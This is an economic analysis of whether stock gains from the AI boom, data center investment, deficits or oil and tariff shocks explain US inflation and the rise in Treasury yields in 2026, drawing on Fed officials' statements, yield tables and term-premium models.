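Few officials have publicly blamed inflation on shareholders' spending. In March, Jerome Powell, who was Fed chairman until the spring, pointed to construction instead. He said that building data centers everywhere was putting pressure on many goods and services and probably pushing inflation up (Roytburg, 2026, *Jerome Powell says you're right to blame data centers*). He also thought that AI probably raises the neutral rate in the near term, because demand was running ahead of any gain in productivity.

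| Official | When (2026) | Mechanism named | View on rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell | March | AI investment | AI probably raises the neutral rate for now |
| Goolsbee | May | Spending in anticipation of future productivity | The Fed should be more open to increases |
| Warsh | September and October | Strong consumer spending and high-tech investment, with no mention of share gains | One increase, then a pause |
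| Waller | November | Companies' growing willingness to raise prices | Consider a half-point increase |
| Alberto Musalem, St. Louis Fed | November | Healthy growth, with rates too low to restrain borrowing and spending | Several increases before spring 2027 |

Goolsbee's mechanism includes the wealth effect as well as spending by companies.

Federal Reserve officials have often mentioned share gains in their meetings. In October 2025 they noted that these gains were supporting high-income households while lower-income groups were cutting back, according to investingLive (2025). In January 2026 they generally agreed that consumer spending had been resilient, "importantly supported by gains in household wealth," according to the minutes reprinted in TrendMacro's *Data Insights* (2026). In June most officials credited share gains and tax refunds, Newsquawk (2026) reported. In July only some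 mentioned share gains.

Officials linked share gains to spending and AI investment to inflation, but they seldom said that shareholders' spending was causing inflation. In June most of them thought that growth above the economy's potential, partly due to AI investment, could make inflation last longer. In July several thought that AI investment was already raising prices broadly through higher aggregate demand, or soon would, while several others saw its effects on prices in only a few categories.

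Fed officials came closest to discussing the wealth effect when they talked about financial conditions. William Dudley, a former president of the New York Fed, once defined these by short- and long-term Treasury rates, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, the value of the dollar, and share prices. Some officials said in July that financial conditions might not be restrictive enough to bring inflation back to 2 percent. Warsh said in September that he would be "hard-pressed" to call them restrictive, and share prices near record highs were surely part of the reason. In October he described conditions as tighter but still not tight.

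In 2016, after he had left the Fed's board, Warsh complained that the Fed seemed to follow asset prices more than economic data. Given that criticism, he would probably avoid citing share prices as the reason for a rate increase now that he is chairman, so his silence is weak evidence that they play no part.

### Prices that data centers have pushed up

The clearest effect of AI on prices comes from shortages of things that data centers need, such as memory chips. Carollo and colleagues found that the resulting price increases, together with higher software prices, had raised headline inflation, which includes food and energy. They expect the prices of some inputs to rise further for a while, because demand exceeds what factories can produce.

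Consumers pay some of these costs. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, a Minneapolis Fed article, describes price increases at Apple in June, including 25 percent on the iPad Air, and at the game company Nintendo. Both companies blamed the cost of memory and storage. Hardware prices also affected the official "software" category, which included items such as flash drives until the Bureau of Economic Analysis removed them. Fed economists estimated that these items may have caused about a quarter of the category's price increase between November 2025 and March 2026.

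Data centers can also raise household electricity bills. In *Data center boom expected to raise electricity component of PCE inflation*, Kay, Kilian and Taylor built a model of the US power market for the Dallas Fed. The model calculates the cheapest set of power plants that can meet demand in each hour and each of 22 regions. When data centers use more power, more expensive plants have to run, and the wholesale price rises. Wholesale power makes up about half of the retail price of electricity, and electricity is 1.27 percent of consumer spending, so a 10 percent rise in wholesale prices raises retail electricity prices by about 5 percent and the overall price level by about 0.06 percent.

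In the two scenarios they consider most relevant, Kay and colleagues forecast that data centers will add 0.02 to 0.05 percentage points to inflation in 2026 and 0.04 to 0.13 points by the end of the decade. If solar and wind power grow much more slowly than planned, the effect in 2030 could be up to 0.10 points larger. In an extreme case, with every proposed data center connected to the grid and running at full capacity, the effect in 2030 would be 1.02 points. Kay and colleagues call this highly implausible, since companies often apply in several places for a data center they will build only once. The forecasts assume that utilities pass on higher costs within a year, although state regulators often take longer.

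Higher prices for chips or electricity do not have to cause general inflation. A family that pays more for a laptop on the same income has less to spend elsewhere, which holds other prices down. Central banks usually ignore such increases if they expect them to be brief. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, told Horwich that AI's effect on prices could last longer than a tariff's because data center construction may go on for years. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers* that several officials thought in October that the pressure on prices was already spreading beyond the industries this construction directly affects.

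### What inflation from a wealth effect would look like

If shareholders' spending were raising inflation, prices would rise fastest for the things rich households spend their extra money on, such as restaurants, hotels, travel, home renovation and private schools. Most of these services need a lot of labor, so their workers' wages should rise too. Both price and wage increases should be larger in places whose residents own a lot of stock.

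Some evidence suggests that the extra demand has reached prices. Fed staff found in July that inflation in services other than housing had picked up over the previous year, offsetting a slowdown in housing costs. In January, business contacts told several officials that sales to higher-income customers were strong and sales to lower-income customers were soft. But the contacts were describing sales rather than prices, and total demand may rise very little if poorer households cut back as rich ones spend more.

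Rising share prices also raise some service prices directly. The PCE price index, which the Fed uses for its inflation target, includes fees for managing investments. Managers usually charge a percentage of assets, so when share prices rise, customers pay more for the same service, and statisticians count this as a price increase. If such fees made up 1.5 percent of consumer spending and rose by 10 percent, they would add 0.15 percentage points to inflation. This isn't a wealth effect, because consumers haven't decided to buy more, but it could still influence the Fed.

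The consumer price index leaves out most of these fees. This may be one reason core inflation in August was about 3.2 percent on the PCE measure but only 2.4 percent on the consumer price index, according to figures Warsh gave in September. Housing is probably a bigger reason, because its weight in the consumer price index is about twice its weight in the PCE measure and housing inflation has slowed.

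Slowing wage growth is evidence against a strong wealth effect on inflation. Average hourly earnings rose 3.1 percent over the year to August, a smaller increase than the year before, according to the Federal Reserve's September minutes. Growth in the employment cost index, a broader measure of pay, also slowed, to 3.3 percent. In the county data, higher demand raised wages noticeably within two years, so a large amount of extra demand should have made pay accelerate. Several officials did report large pay increases for electricians, machinists and engineers, which suggests demand from data center construction rather than from consumer spending in places like restaurants.

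A better test would compare prices in cities with many shareholders and cities with few. Researchers could use the government's consumer price indexes for about two dozen metropolitan areas to compare prices before and after the boom, as Chodorow-Reich and colleagues did with payrolls. No published study appears to have done this for the AI boom. The effect of share gains would be difficult to isolate, because cities with large gains, such as Seattle and San Francisco, also have a booming technology industry.

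The likely effect on inflation is also small enough that tariffs and energy prices can easily hide it. In Furman's simulation, the gains on AI shares add about 0.3 percent to GDP. With a Phillips curve slope of 0.2, that would raise inflation by 0.06 percentage points, and the weaker response in FRB/US gives even less. If all share gains together raised demand by 1 percent of GDP, the effect would be 0.2 points. Core inflation was 1.3 points above the Fed's target in October, so shareholders' spending would explain roughly 5 to 15 percent of the excess.

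### Other explanations for the inflation

Tariffs and oil are the leading alternative to extra demand as an explanation for inflation. In July, Fed staff expected inflation to fall to about 2 percent in 2028 as the effects of tariffs and the Middle East conflict faded. They put unemployment close to its long-run level and expected GDP to grow only slightly faster than the economy's capacity in 2027, supported by financial conditions and AI investment. In this forecast, excess demand contributes only a little to current inflation.

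Officials have grown less confident that inflation will fade on its own. According to Rugaber, the "vast majority" worried in October that it could persist even if gas prices kept falling and the effects of tariffs and AI construction wore off. Waller said that core inflation had run at an annual rate of about 3.5 percent over three months, and that businesses increasingly believed their customers could accept price increases of about 3 percent. A wealth effect could help explain this if large share gains have made some customers less sensitive to prices, but businesses and customers may simply have become used to inflation after nearly six years above target.

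AI could also lower inflation by making companies more productive. Horwich describes European research that found lower inflation in industries where more firms had adopted AI. The U.S. evidence is weak so far. Software companies were among the first to use AI heavily, yet software prices have been flat or rising since generative AI appeared. One of the most careful measures of productivity, from the San Francisco Fed, has been falling since 2024. Other measures look better. Powell said in March that he had never expected so many years of high productivity growth, though he did not credit generative AI for it. McKay doubts that the early gains will make data centers easier to build, because those gains are mostly in office work.

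McKay has another objection to the idea that an investment boom is overheating the economy. The five largest investors in data centers may spend close to $1 trillion in 2027, nearly a fifth of all private investment. But total private investment has been roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, because home building and other construction have shrunk. Warsh said in October that capital spending was a historically high share of GDP. Both can be true, because McKay's figure includes housing and Warsh was talking about businesses.

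AI investment may have pushed up interest rates even though total investment is flat. High rates are one reason people are building fewer homes, so the flat total may partly result from that pressure. Still, McKay's point weakens the case that AI investment is the main source of excess demand, though not the case that shareholders' spending is. Assuming that people spend 3 cents of each dollar they gain on shares, he estimates that these gains have added between 0.5 and 1 percent of GDP to consumption, which he calls "pretty big." The range implies gains of about $6 trillion to $11 trillion. Household shareholdings have risen by about $35 trillion since the end of 2022, so he seems to be counting only part of the increase.

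McKay and his colleague Cristina Arellano doubt another part of Goolsbee's story, that many households spend more today because they expect AI to make them richer. The falling saving rate is at least evidence against the opposite idea, that fear of AI is making people save. The wealth effect would work even if McKay and Arellano are right, because a shareholder whose account has doubled doesn't need any view about future productivity to spend more.

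### How far officials expect to go

AI investment is also harder for the Fed to restrain than shareholders' spending. Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, told clients in November that AI-related demand was "largely beyond the Fed's reach," according to Lichtenberg. To offset that demand and higher oil prices, the Fed would need to bring the rate-sensitive parts of the economy close to recession. Higher rates restrain shareholders' spending by reducing share prices, so a given rise in rates would reduce excess demand more if much of it came from shareholders.

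The September projections show how large and lasting a response officials had in mind. The median official expected the policy rate to be 4.1 percent at the end of both 2026 and 2027. EY's *FOMC Meeting, September 15-16* gives 3.9 percent for 2028, 3.6 percent for 2029, and 3.2 percent in the longer run, slightly higher than before. If the rate then stayed at 3.2 percent, it would average about 3.4 percent over the ten years from 2027:

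(4.1 + 3.9 + 3.6 + 7 × 3.2) ÷ 10 = 3.4

Without the temporary period of higher rates, the average would be 3.2 percent. By officials' projections, everything that keeps the policy rate above its long-run level, including tariffs, oil, AI investment and shareholders' spending, therefore adds only about 0.2 percentage points to the 10-year average. Inflation news since September may have raised the projections, but an extra half a point on the policy rate for three years would add only another 0.15 points. A lasting increase in the neutral rate would matter more, but officials have revised their estimate of the long-run rate only slightly.

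The 10-year yield was 5.01 percent on December 4, about 1.6 points above the average policy rate that Federal Reserve officials' September projections imply. Either investors expect much higher policy rates than officials projected, or they want a large term premium.

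## Bond prices: testing the rival explanations

Bond prices offer some evidence on why yields are high. Treasury notes and bonds have maturities of two to thirty years, and the causes commentators propose should affect short and long ones differently. If the Fed has to fight a burst of spending for three years, the 2-year yield should rise a lot, the 10-year yield less, and interest rates in the 2040s hardly at all. If government debt will keep growing for decades, the biggest effect should be on rates in the distant future.

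### Five explanations and who holds them

Among the explanations for the rise in yields, shareholders' spending has the fewest outright supporters. Furman and McKay both count it as one part of an AI boom that adds to demand, and neither claims it accounts for most of the rise. It works through the policy rate, so it should raise yields only for as long as investors expect the Fed to offset the extra demand. Distant forward rates would respond only if investors thought share wealth would stay high relative to income for decades, because households would then save less over that period. Few investors can be sure of that when share prices are so high relative to past earnings.

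A more popular explanation is that hyperscalers are competing with the government for investors' money. An insurer with $1 billion to invest for 30 years can buy Treasury bonds or Alphabet bonds, and the more of both there are for sale, the higher the yield each seller has to offer. Vivek Paul of the BlackRock Investment Institute told Robertson that this competition was "relatively unprecedented in recent times." US companies of all kinds had sold $1.68 trillion of bonds by late August, nearly 27 percent more than in the same months of 2025, according to the Reuters report *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026). Jacob Manoukian, head of US investment strategy at JPMorgan Private Bank, told Reuters that AI-related bond sales could equal half of the Treasury's sales of interest-paying bonds by the end of the year. He presumably meant net sales, after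 subtracting bonds that mature, because the Treasury's gross sales run to trillions of dollars. The pressure could last. In Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher*, the investment adviser Blaine Townsend argues that the companies paid for the first $2 trillion of the buildout from their own cash and are now turning to lenders to help fund an estimated $5 trillion by 2030.

The economist Robin Brooks blames the budget deficit instead. In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026), he argues that the AI explanation is popular in Washington because it distracts from government borrowing. Some investors also fear that the government will issue so many new bonds that the ones they own lose value, according to Marketplace's *Treasury interest rates are up because they're looking risky* (2026). In August the Treasury bought back more of its long-term bonds than investors had expected.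 Brooks and many others saw this as an attempt to hold yields down, but yields kept rising.

Matthew Klein, who writes an economics newsletter, thinks investors are becoming more confident about growth. In *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually*, Klein (2026) notes that Americans' incomes and spending were rising by about 7 percent a year in dollar terms, which makes a 5 percent yield look low. Governments are paying for weapons and energy supplies while companies pay for data centers. With few idle workers and machines, someone has to spend less on other things, and higher interest rates encourage that. But inflation accounts for about half of the 7 percent, and a 10-year yield depends on growth over ten years, which weakens the argument. Manoukian offers a narrower version, suggesting that bond investors expect AI investment to raise productivity. Klein thinks a productivity boom like that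 of 1997 to 2004 would probably raise rates, but he doesn't see one in the data yet.

Inflation risk from oil and tariffs is the remaining explanation. National Mortgage News' *Global bond slump sends long-term borrowing costs to highest in decades* (2026) attributed rising yields around the world to fears that geopolitical turmoil would make economies more prone to supply shocks. The Capital Spectator's *10‑Year Yield Premium Rises on Inflation Risk and Fed Uncertainty* compared the 10-year yield with the average of three fair-value models. The yield matched that average in October 2025 but was 0.51 percentage points above it in July 2026, which the site blamed on the Iran conflict and doubts about the Fed's plans. Charts in Chinn's *Yields Up (Again), Yield Curve Steepening* (2026) show that yields at every maturity rose after the war began at the end of February, which is consistent with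 the inflation explanation. But hyperscalers' borrowing surged in the same year, so the timing also fits the AI explanation.

The next table shows what should happen if each explanation is right. The bottom row shows what happened between February 10, shortly before the war, and December 2.

| Explanation | 2-year yield | 10-year yield | Forward rate, years 11 to 20 | Inflation compensation | When AI shares fall |
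|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' spending | Up most | Up by less | Little change | Little change, if investors trust the Fed | 2-year and 10-year yields fall, distant forward rate barely moves |
| AI investment and hyperscalers' borrowing | Up, through demand | Up | Up, if investors expect years of borrowing | Little change | Yields of all lengths fall, if investors expect less building |
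| Budget deficits | Little change | Up | Up most | Little change, unless investors think the Fed will tolerate inflation | Little change |
| Stronger growth | Up | Up | Up, if the growth lasts | Little change | Yields of all lengths fall, if growth prospects are worse |
| Inflation risk from oil and tariffs | Up | Up by less | Up only if investors fear repeated shocks | Up, mainly for the next few years | Little change |
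| Actual change (points) | +1.41 | +0.93 | About +0.35 to +0.5 | −0.16 | Long yields fell most in October, short and medium ones in November |

The explanations overlap. For example, shareholders' spending is one source of growth, and a deficit adds to demand for goods and services as well as to the supply of bonds.

### Short yields rose most

The February figures come from the market report *The 30-year U.S. Treasury yield rate fell* (2026), and the December figures come from the Federal Reserve's *H.15 Selected Interest Rates* (2026).

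| Percent | February 10 | December 2 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-year yield | 3.45 | 4.86 | +1.41 |
| 10-year yield | 4.14 | 5.07 | +0.93 |
| 30-year yield | 4.78 | 5.42 | +0.64 |
| 10-year real yield | 1.82 | 2.91 | +1.09 |
| 10-year inflation compensation | 2.32 | 2.16 | −0.16 |

Yields rose less on longer bonds, as they would if investors expected a higher policy rate over the next few years. Yet distant forward rates rose as well. The 10-year and 30-year yields imply a rate for years 11 to 30, which should behave much like the rate for years 11 to 20. The implied rate rose 0.49 percentage points by simple averaging, or about 0.35 points after allowing for the interest that bondholders receive before maturity.

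A cause that investors expected to fade within ten years would not have changed that distant rate, while a permanent one would have raised it about as much as the 10-year yield. The 10-year yield rose by 0.93 points and the distant rate by 0.35 to 0.5, so very roughly half of the rise came from causes that investors expect to fade. Shareholders' spending accounts for only part of that half, because AI construction, oil and tariffs also contributed to it.

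A few years of strong demand also does not easily explain why the distant rate is so high. In early December the 10-year and 20-year yields implied a rate of about 5.9 percent for years 11 to 20 by simple averaging, and slightly over 6 percent after allowing for interest payments. Fed officials expected their policy rate to settle at 3.2 percent in the long run. Investors therefore either think that estimate is far too low or want a lot of compensation for lending that far ahead.

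Inflation compensation is the weakest point of the oil and tariff explanation. It was 2.19 percent over five years and 2.16 percent over ten, so investors weren't paying for protection against several years of high inflation. These figures are close to what investors would want if they expected the Fed to meet its target, because inflation-protected bonds follow the consumer price index, which normally rises a little faster than the PCE index that the Fed targets.

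### Expected policy rates and the term premium

In most models, higher expected policy rates account for the largest part of the past year's rise, but the size of that part varies. In the New York Fed's model, which Vizer reported, they account for 0.54 of the 0.90 points in the year to December 4. The San Francisco Fed's *Treasury Yield Premiums* (2026) uses a different model and covers almost the same period, November 20, 2025, to November 19, 2026.

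| San Francisco Fed model, percent | November 2025 | November 2026 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-year yield | 3.54 | 4.72 | +1.18 |
| Expected policy rate, average over two years | 3.42 | 4.48 | +1.06 |
| 2-year term premium | 0.11 | 0.24 | +0.13 |
| 10-year yield | 4.17 | 5.04 | +0.87 |
| Expected policy rate, average over ten years | 3.06 | 3.72 | +0.66 |
| 10-year term premium | 1.11 | 1.31 | +0.20 |

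These figures also give the change in expected policy rates for years three to ten:

(10 × 0.66 − 2 × 1.06) ÷ 8 = 0.56 points

If the model is right, investors expect the policy rate in distant years to be more than half a point higher than they did a year ago. The Fed would have dealt with today's extra spending long before then. A wealth effect that lasts three to five years could explain some of the increase in rates expected over the next two years, but little of the increase expected in those later years.

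McBride (2026), in *Lawler*, published the housing economist Tom Lawler's comparison of three models of the 10-year yield, including the one that Federal Reserve Board staff favor. In the New York and San Francisco Fed models, expected policy rates accounted for almost all of the yield's rise from the end of 2025 to October 16, 2026. In the Board's model, the term premium accounted for slightly less than half. Inflation compensation had barely changed, so Lawler concluded that investors had raised their estimate of the neutral real rate, and by more than Fed officials had raised theirs. He suspects AI borrowing is the cause, because expected real rates began to rise at about the time that AI companies' actual and planned borrowing surged. The timing is weak evidence, because a war and higher inflation came in the same year.

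These differences are a reason not to rely heavily on any one model. In the New York model, the term premium accounted for almost none of the rise up to mid-October in Lawler's comparison, but 40 percent of the rise over the year to December in Vizer's, although the start and end dates differ by only a few weeks. Commentators can also reach different conclusions depending on whether they look at the level of the term premium or its change. The Korea Daily's *US Long-Term Treasury Yields Surge* (2026) reported that the term premium was at a 12-year high in early October and blamed the national debt and demand for AI investment, although the premium contributed little to that year's rise in two of the three models.

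Two economists at the Federal Reserve Board studied the distant forward rate directly. Covitz and Engstrom (2026), in *Why have far-forward nominal Treasury rates increased so much*, looked at the rate for a one-year loan that begins nine years from now, which they split into four parts:

forward rate = expected inflation + inflation risk premium + expected real short rate + real risk premium

Expected inflation and the inflation risk premium, estimated from surveys and inflation-protected bonds, had not risen in recent years. Three estimates of the expected real short rate had risen only a little or had fallen. The real risk premium, calculated by subtracting those other components from the bond yield, accounted for all of an increase of about 2 percentage points in the total risk premium over a few years.

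Covitz and Engstrom attribute this to two risks. The first is a supply shock, such as an oil crisis, that raises inflation and weakens the economy at the same time. The Fed may then have to raise real interest rates during a recession, so long-term bonds lose value just when their owners are worst off, and investors want a higher return for taking that risk. The second is that investors come to doubt whether the government can sustain its debt, which the Congressional Budget Office expects to reach nearly 120 percent of GDP in about ten years. In both cases, inflation compensation can stay flat if investors trust the Fed to bring inflation back down. This year's fall in inflation compensation is therefore evidence that investors don't fear lasting inflation, but they may still fear more oil shocks.

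This is good support for the deficit and supply-shock explanations over the past five years. It is weaker evidence about 2026, since the study appeared in February, before most of this year's rise. The study treats whatever the other three parts leave unexplained as the risk premium, so that figure includes any errors in those parts. It would also include any premium that investors want for absorbing large amounts of new corporate debt, and the study does not consider AI companies' borrowing. Over the past 50 years, changes in the distant forward rate explain more than 80 percent of the variation in yearly changes in the 10-year yield. Since February, however, the distant rate has risen at most about half as much as the 10-year yield, which suggests that expectations of the Fed mattered more than usual.

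### Mid-October: an AI scare and hot inflation

Two episodes in the autumn showed how yields move when AI shares and bonds fall. The first began with CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI and depends heavily on borrowed money. In the second week of October its bonds fell below 80 cents on the dollar, and the debt that financed other big data centers also fell sharply in price. On October 14 the government reported higher consumer price inflation than forecasters expected. The next day it reported that producer prices excluding food and energy rose 0.7 percent in September, against a forecast of 0.3 percent.

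News like that normally raises yields. But on October 15 the 10-year yield fell by 9 basis points to 5.10 percent and the 30-year yield by 10 points to 5.43 percent, while the 2-year yield slipped to 4.77 percent. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, concluded that investors were worrying about how long the AI investment boom could last. He also cited an estimate by the research firm Gartner that data center operators need $8.5 trillion of revenue by 2030 to cover their costs and earn healthy returns, compared with projected revenue of $3.6 trillion. A week later, yields again fell sharply even though oil prices rose, and the sharpest move of the morning followed news about CoreWeave's bonds, according to Mortgage News Daily's *Don't Overthink It. Same Old (New) Story* (2026).

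This is the best evidence that AI was holding yields up, but the pattern doesn't point to shareholders' spending. If investors had expected shareholders to spend less after their losses, reducing the need for the Fed to keep interest rates high, the 2-year yield should have fallen most, but it fell least. The 30-year yield fell as much as the 10-year yield, so the forward rate for the distant future also fell by about 10 basis points, which fits less borrowing or slower growth better than a wealth effect. However, inflation reports were pushing up the 2-year yield on the same days and may have hidden a fall caused by the wealth effect.

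Two other things lowered yields whichever explanation is right. One was demand for safety. Investors who sell falling shares often buy Treasury bonds, since these usually gain value in a recession that starts with weak demand. RSM's *Market Minute* (2026) reported that investors had moved into bonds during the sell-off in technology shares and that the term premium had eased. The other was the low price of bonds. Mortgage News Daily's *Exciting Times, But Don't Get Too Excited* (2026) argued that yields of 5.34 to 5.35 percent had been high enough to attract buyers and that selling had lost momentum.

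### November: Brooks's "natural experiment"

The midterm elections on November 3 brought a larger test. Investors feared that the results would lead to tighter rules and slower permits for data centers, and AI shares fell. The S&P 500 dropped 3.4 percent, from about 7,643 in late October to 7,385 on November 6, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 lost 5.7 percent.

Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, called the week a perfect "natural experiment." If AI had been driving up long-term yields, he reasoned, bad news for AI should lower them. He found that the rate for the ten years that begin ten years from now did not fall with the 2-year and 10-year yields. He also cited the November 6 jobs report, which showed that employers had added 165,000 jobs in October when forecasters had expected 70,000. That surprise was about 1.2 times the usual size, and the 2-year yield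 rose by 5 basis points, more than it usually does after a surprise that large. Investors who thought that US growth depended on AI, he argued, would have reacted less. He concluded that yields were high because of the deficit.

Other data support his description of what happened. EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Yields Ease as 10-Year Rate Stands at 4.9167%* (2026) gives the Treasury's official yields for election day as 4.95 percent for ten years and 5.32 percent for thirty. The Xinhua Finance report *就业韧性强化紧缩预期 美债收益率曲线趋平* (王, 2026) gives closing yields for November 9 and that day's changes, which imply yields of 4.86 and 5.27 percent on November 6. Between election day and November 6, the 10-year yield fell by 9 basis points and the 30-year yield by 5. The rate for years 11 to 30 fell by 1 to 3 basis points, which is within the error of this rough calculation.

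The 5-basis-point rise after the jobs report also checks out, although one headline seems to contradict it. 24/7 Wall St.'s *2-Year Treasury Yield Drops 12 Basis Points to 4.46% After Jobs Data* (2026) uses figures from a Federal Reserve database that usually lags by a day, so its 4.46 percent is probably the yield on November 5, before the report. The Xinhua Finance figures imply a yield of 4.51 percent on November 6.

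But the conclusion doesn't follow from the jobs report. Unemployment also fell from 4.3 to 4.1 percent, and officials raised their figures for August and September by a total of 84,000 jobs, so it is no surprise that the 2-year yield rose more than the number of new jobs alone would predict. Not everyone saw a strong reaction, either. Mortgage News Daily's *Super Strong Jobs Report NOT Hitting Bonds Like You'd Expect* noted that yields were back near their earlier level within eight minutes and that bonds had already weakened overnight. Its explanation was that bond traders were reacting to falling AI shares, which is almost the opposite of Brooks's reading. Investors can also learn little from a report on October hiring about whether AI had raised yields over the previous year.

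The distant forward rate is better evidence, but mainly against explanations in which AI raises interest rates for decades. If investors had been demanding higher yields because they expected endless borrowing by hyperscalers, or much faster growth into the 2040s, the distant rate should have fallen. Brooks found that short and medium yields fell while the distant rate barely changed, as the wealth effect implies. Chinn put shareholders' losses that week at about $3 trillion. Scaling down the worked example in the theory section implies that a lasting loss of that size would lower the 10-year yield by 5 to 9 basis points, and it fell by 9. That match is weak evidence, because less AI construction or a rush into safe bonds could have had the same effect, and nobody knew whether the losses would last.

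Brooks also writes that the sell-off had essentially no impact on yields, which overstates his own finding. On November 5 the 10-year yield was at its lowest in almost two months, according to dpa-AFX's *Ten-Year Treasury Yield Slumps To Lowest Level In Almost Two Months* (2026).

One week is a short test, and other news also affects bond prices. An election can change what investors expect about taxes and government spending, so a week that began with one is a poor choice for separating the effect of AI from that of the deficit. In October the distant rate did fall when AI bonds were in trouble, and Brooks might have reached a different conclusion if he had chosen that week.

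Yields rose the following week, reversing most of their earlier fall. In a later note that McBride published, Lawler attributed the rise to a high inflation report for October and comments from Fed officials who wanted higher rates. Yields on mortgage bonds jumped by 40 basis points, reversing almost all of their decline since October 14. About 10 basis points of that jump came from a wider gap between mortgage bond and Treasury yields. EconoTimes' *US 10-year Treasury yield falls 0.06 point over week* (2026) implies that on November 12 the 10-year yield was 5.10 percent and the 2-year yield 4.86 percent. The 10-year yield had risen by about 24 basis points in three trading days, and the 2-year yield by about 35.

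The two months as a whole are more informative than either week. Hyperscalers' shares had fallen 27 percent from their peak by November 8, yet on December 2 the 10-year yield was less than 0.3 percentage points below its October high, and the 2-year yield was higher than it had been during the October scare. Spending takes a year or two to adjust to a loss of wealth, but bond investors can act on the expected change sooner. If gains on AI shares had been the main reason for high yields, such a large loss should have lowered yields further.

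### Who is saving and who is borrowing

Brooks's other evidence comes from the national accounts. Every sector's net saving is its saving minus its investment. A company that keeps $100 billion of profit and invests $90 billion is a net saver of $10 billion, which it can lend to others. For the whole country:

households + nonfinancial companies + financial companies + government = current account balance

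The United States runs a current account deficit, which means, roughly, that it borrows from the rest of the world. During the internet bubble, nonfinancial companies switched from net saving to net borrowing, and for a few years their borrowing accounted for the entire current account deficit. In the AI boom, they were still net savers in the first quarter of 2026. The government is the large borrower, so Brooks concludes that the budget deficit is pushing up yields.

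The comparison weakens the idea that companies' demand for funds is as large as it was in 2000. It is less decisive for 2026 because the data stop in March, and hyperscalers sold many of their bonds after that. The total for all companies also hides differences between them. Private investment outside AI fell by about 0.7 percent of GDP between 2023–24 and the third quarter of 2026, so a few companies could borrow heavily while companies as a group still saved.

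A large deficit also doesn't easily explain a sudden rise in yields. The deficit was around 6 percent of GDP in 2024 and 2025 too, and the 10-year yield was lower in early December 2025 than at its peak in October 2023. By the Congressional Budget Office's rule of thumb, each increase in federal debt worth 1 percent of GDP adds about 2 basis points to interest rates. The office expects debt to rise by roughly 20 percent of GDP over the next decade, which would add about 0.4 percentage points, and investors have known about most of that increase for years. If investors treated hyperscalers' bonds like Treasury bonds, $220 billion of them would add just over 1 basis point. The rule is based on past averages, so it can't capture a sudden loss of confidence in the government. Without such a loss, the amounts borrowed are too small to explain a rise of 0.9 percentage points in a year.

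The saving and investment figures don't test the wealth effect, because shareholders who spend their gains reduce households' saving rather than increase companies' borrowing. If the gains on AI shares lead them to spend $205 billion more a year, households' net saving falls by $205 billion, and companies' net saving need not fall. The country then has to borrow more from abroad, or interest rates have to rise until someone else spends less. The chart Brooks uses shows households as net savers, as they usually are, and he doesn't discuss whether they save less than they otherwise would.

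Household saving does look low, at about 3 percent of after-tax income in July. That income is about $24 trillion a year. If households eventually spend an extra 1.7 to 3.2 cents a year for each dollar of stock gains, the real gain of $16 trillion on all shares in the year and a half to mid-2026 would lower saving by $270 billion to $510 billion a year, or 1.1 to 2.1 percent of income. So without the gains the saving rate might eventually be 4 or 5 percent. This is plausible, but saving could be low for other reasons, such as families drawing on savings to pay for more expensive gasoline. The rate was also about 3 percent in the summer of 2022, just after share prices had fallen. The internet bubble is a better precedent for the wealth effect than for Brooks's argument, since households saved less in those years while companies borrowed more. However, later revisions to the official figures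 made the fall in saving much smaller than it first appeared.

### What extra demand can account for

The demand effects estimated in earlier sections are small compared with a rise of 0.9 points. Share gains add less than 0.1 points to the 10-year yield in Furman's simulation and 0.15 to 0.3 points in the worked example. Good news about future productivity could have a larger effect on its own, since the Federal Reserve study of past episodes found an initial effect of about 0.45 points on US real interest rates.

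The 2-year yield is the fairest test of the wealth effect, because it depends mostly on policy over the next two years. If investors expect the policy-rate effect in Furman's simulation to keep growing from 0.35 points toward the 0.6 points that the Fed's rule eventually implies, the effect averages just under 0.5 points over those two years. Share gains account for half of that, or about 0.25 points. The 2-year yield rose by 1.41 points from February to early December, so share gains would explain less than a fifth of the increase, and less still because part of their effect dates from before February. By comparison, one inflation report and a few speeches by Fed officials raised the yield by 0.35 points in the second week of November.
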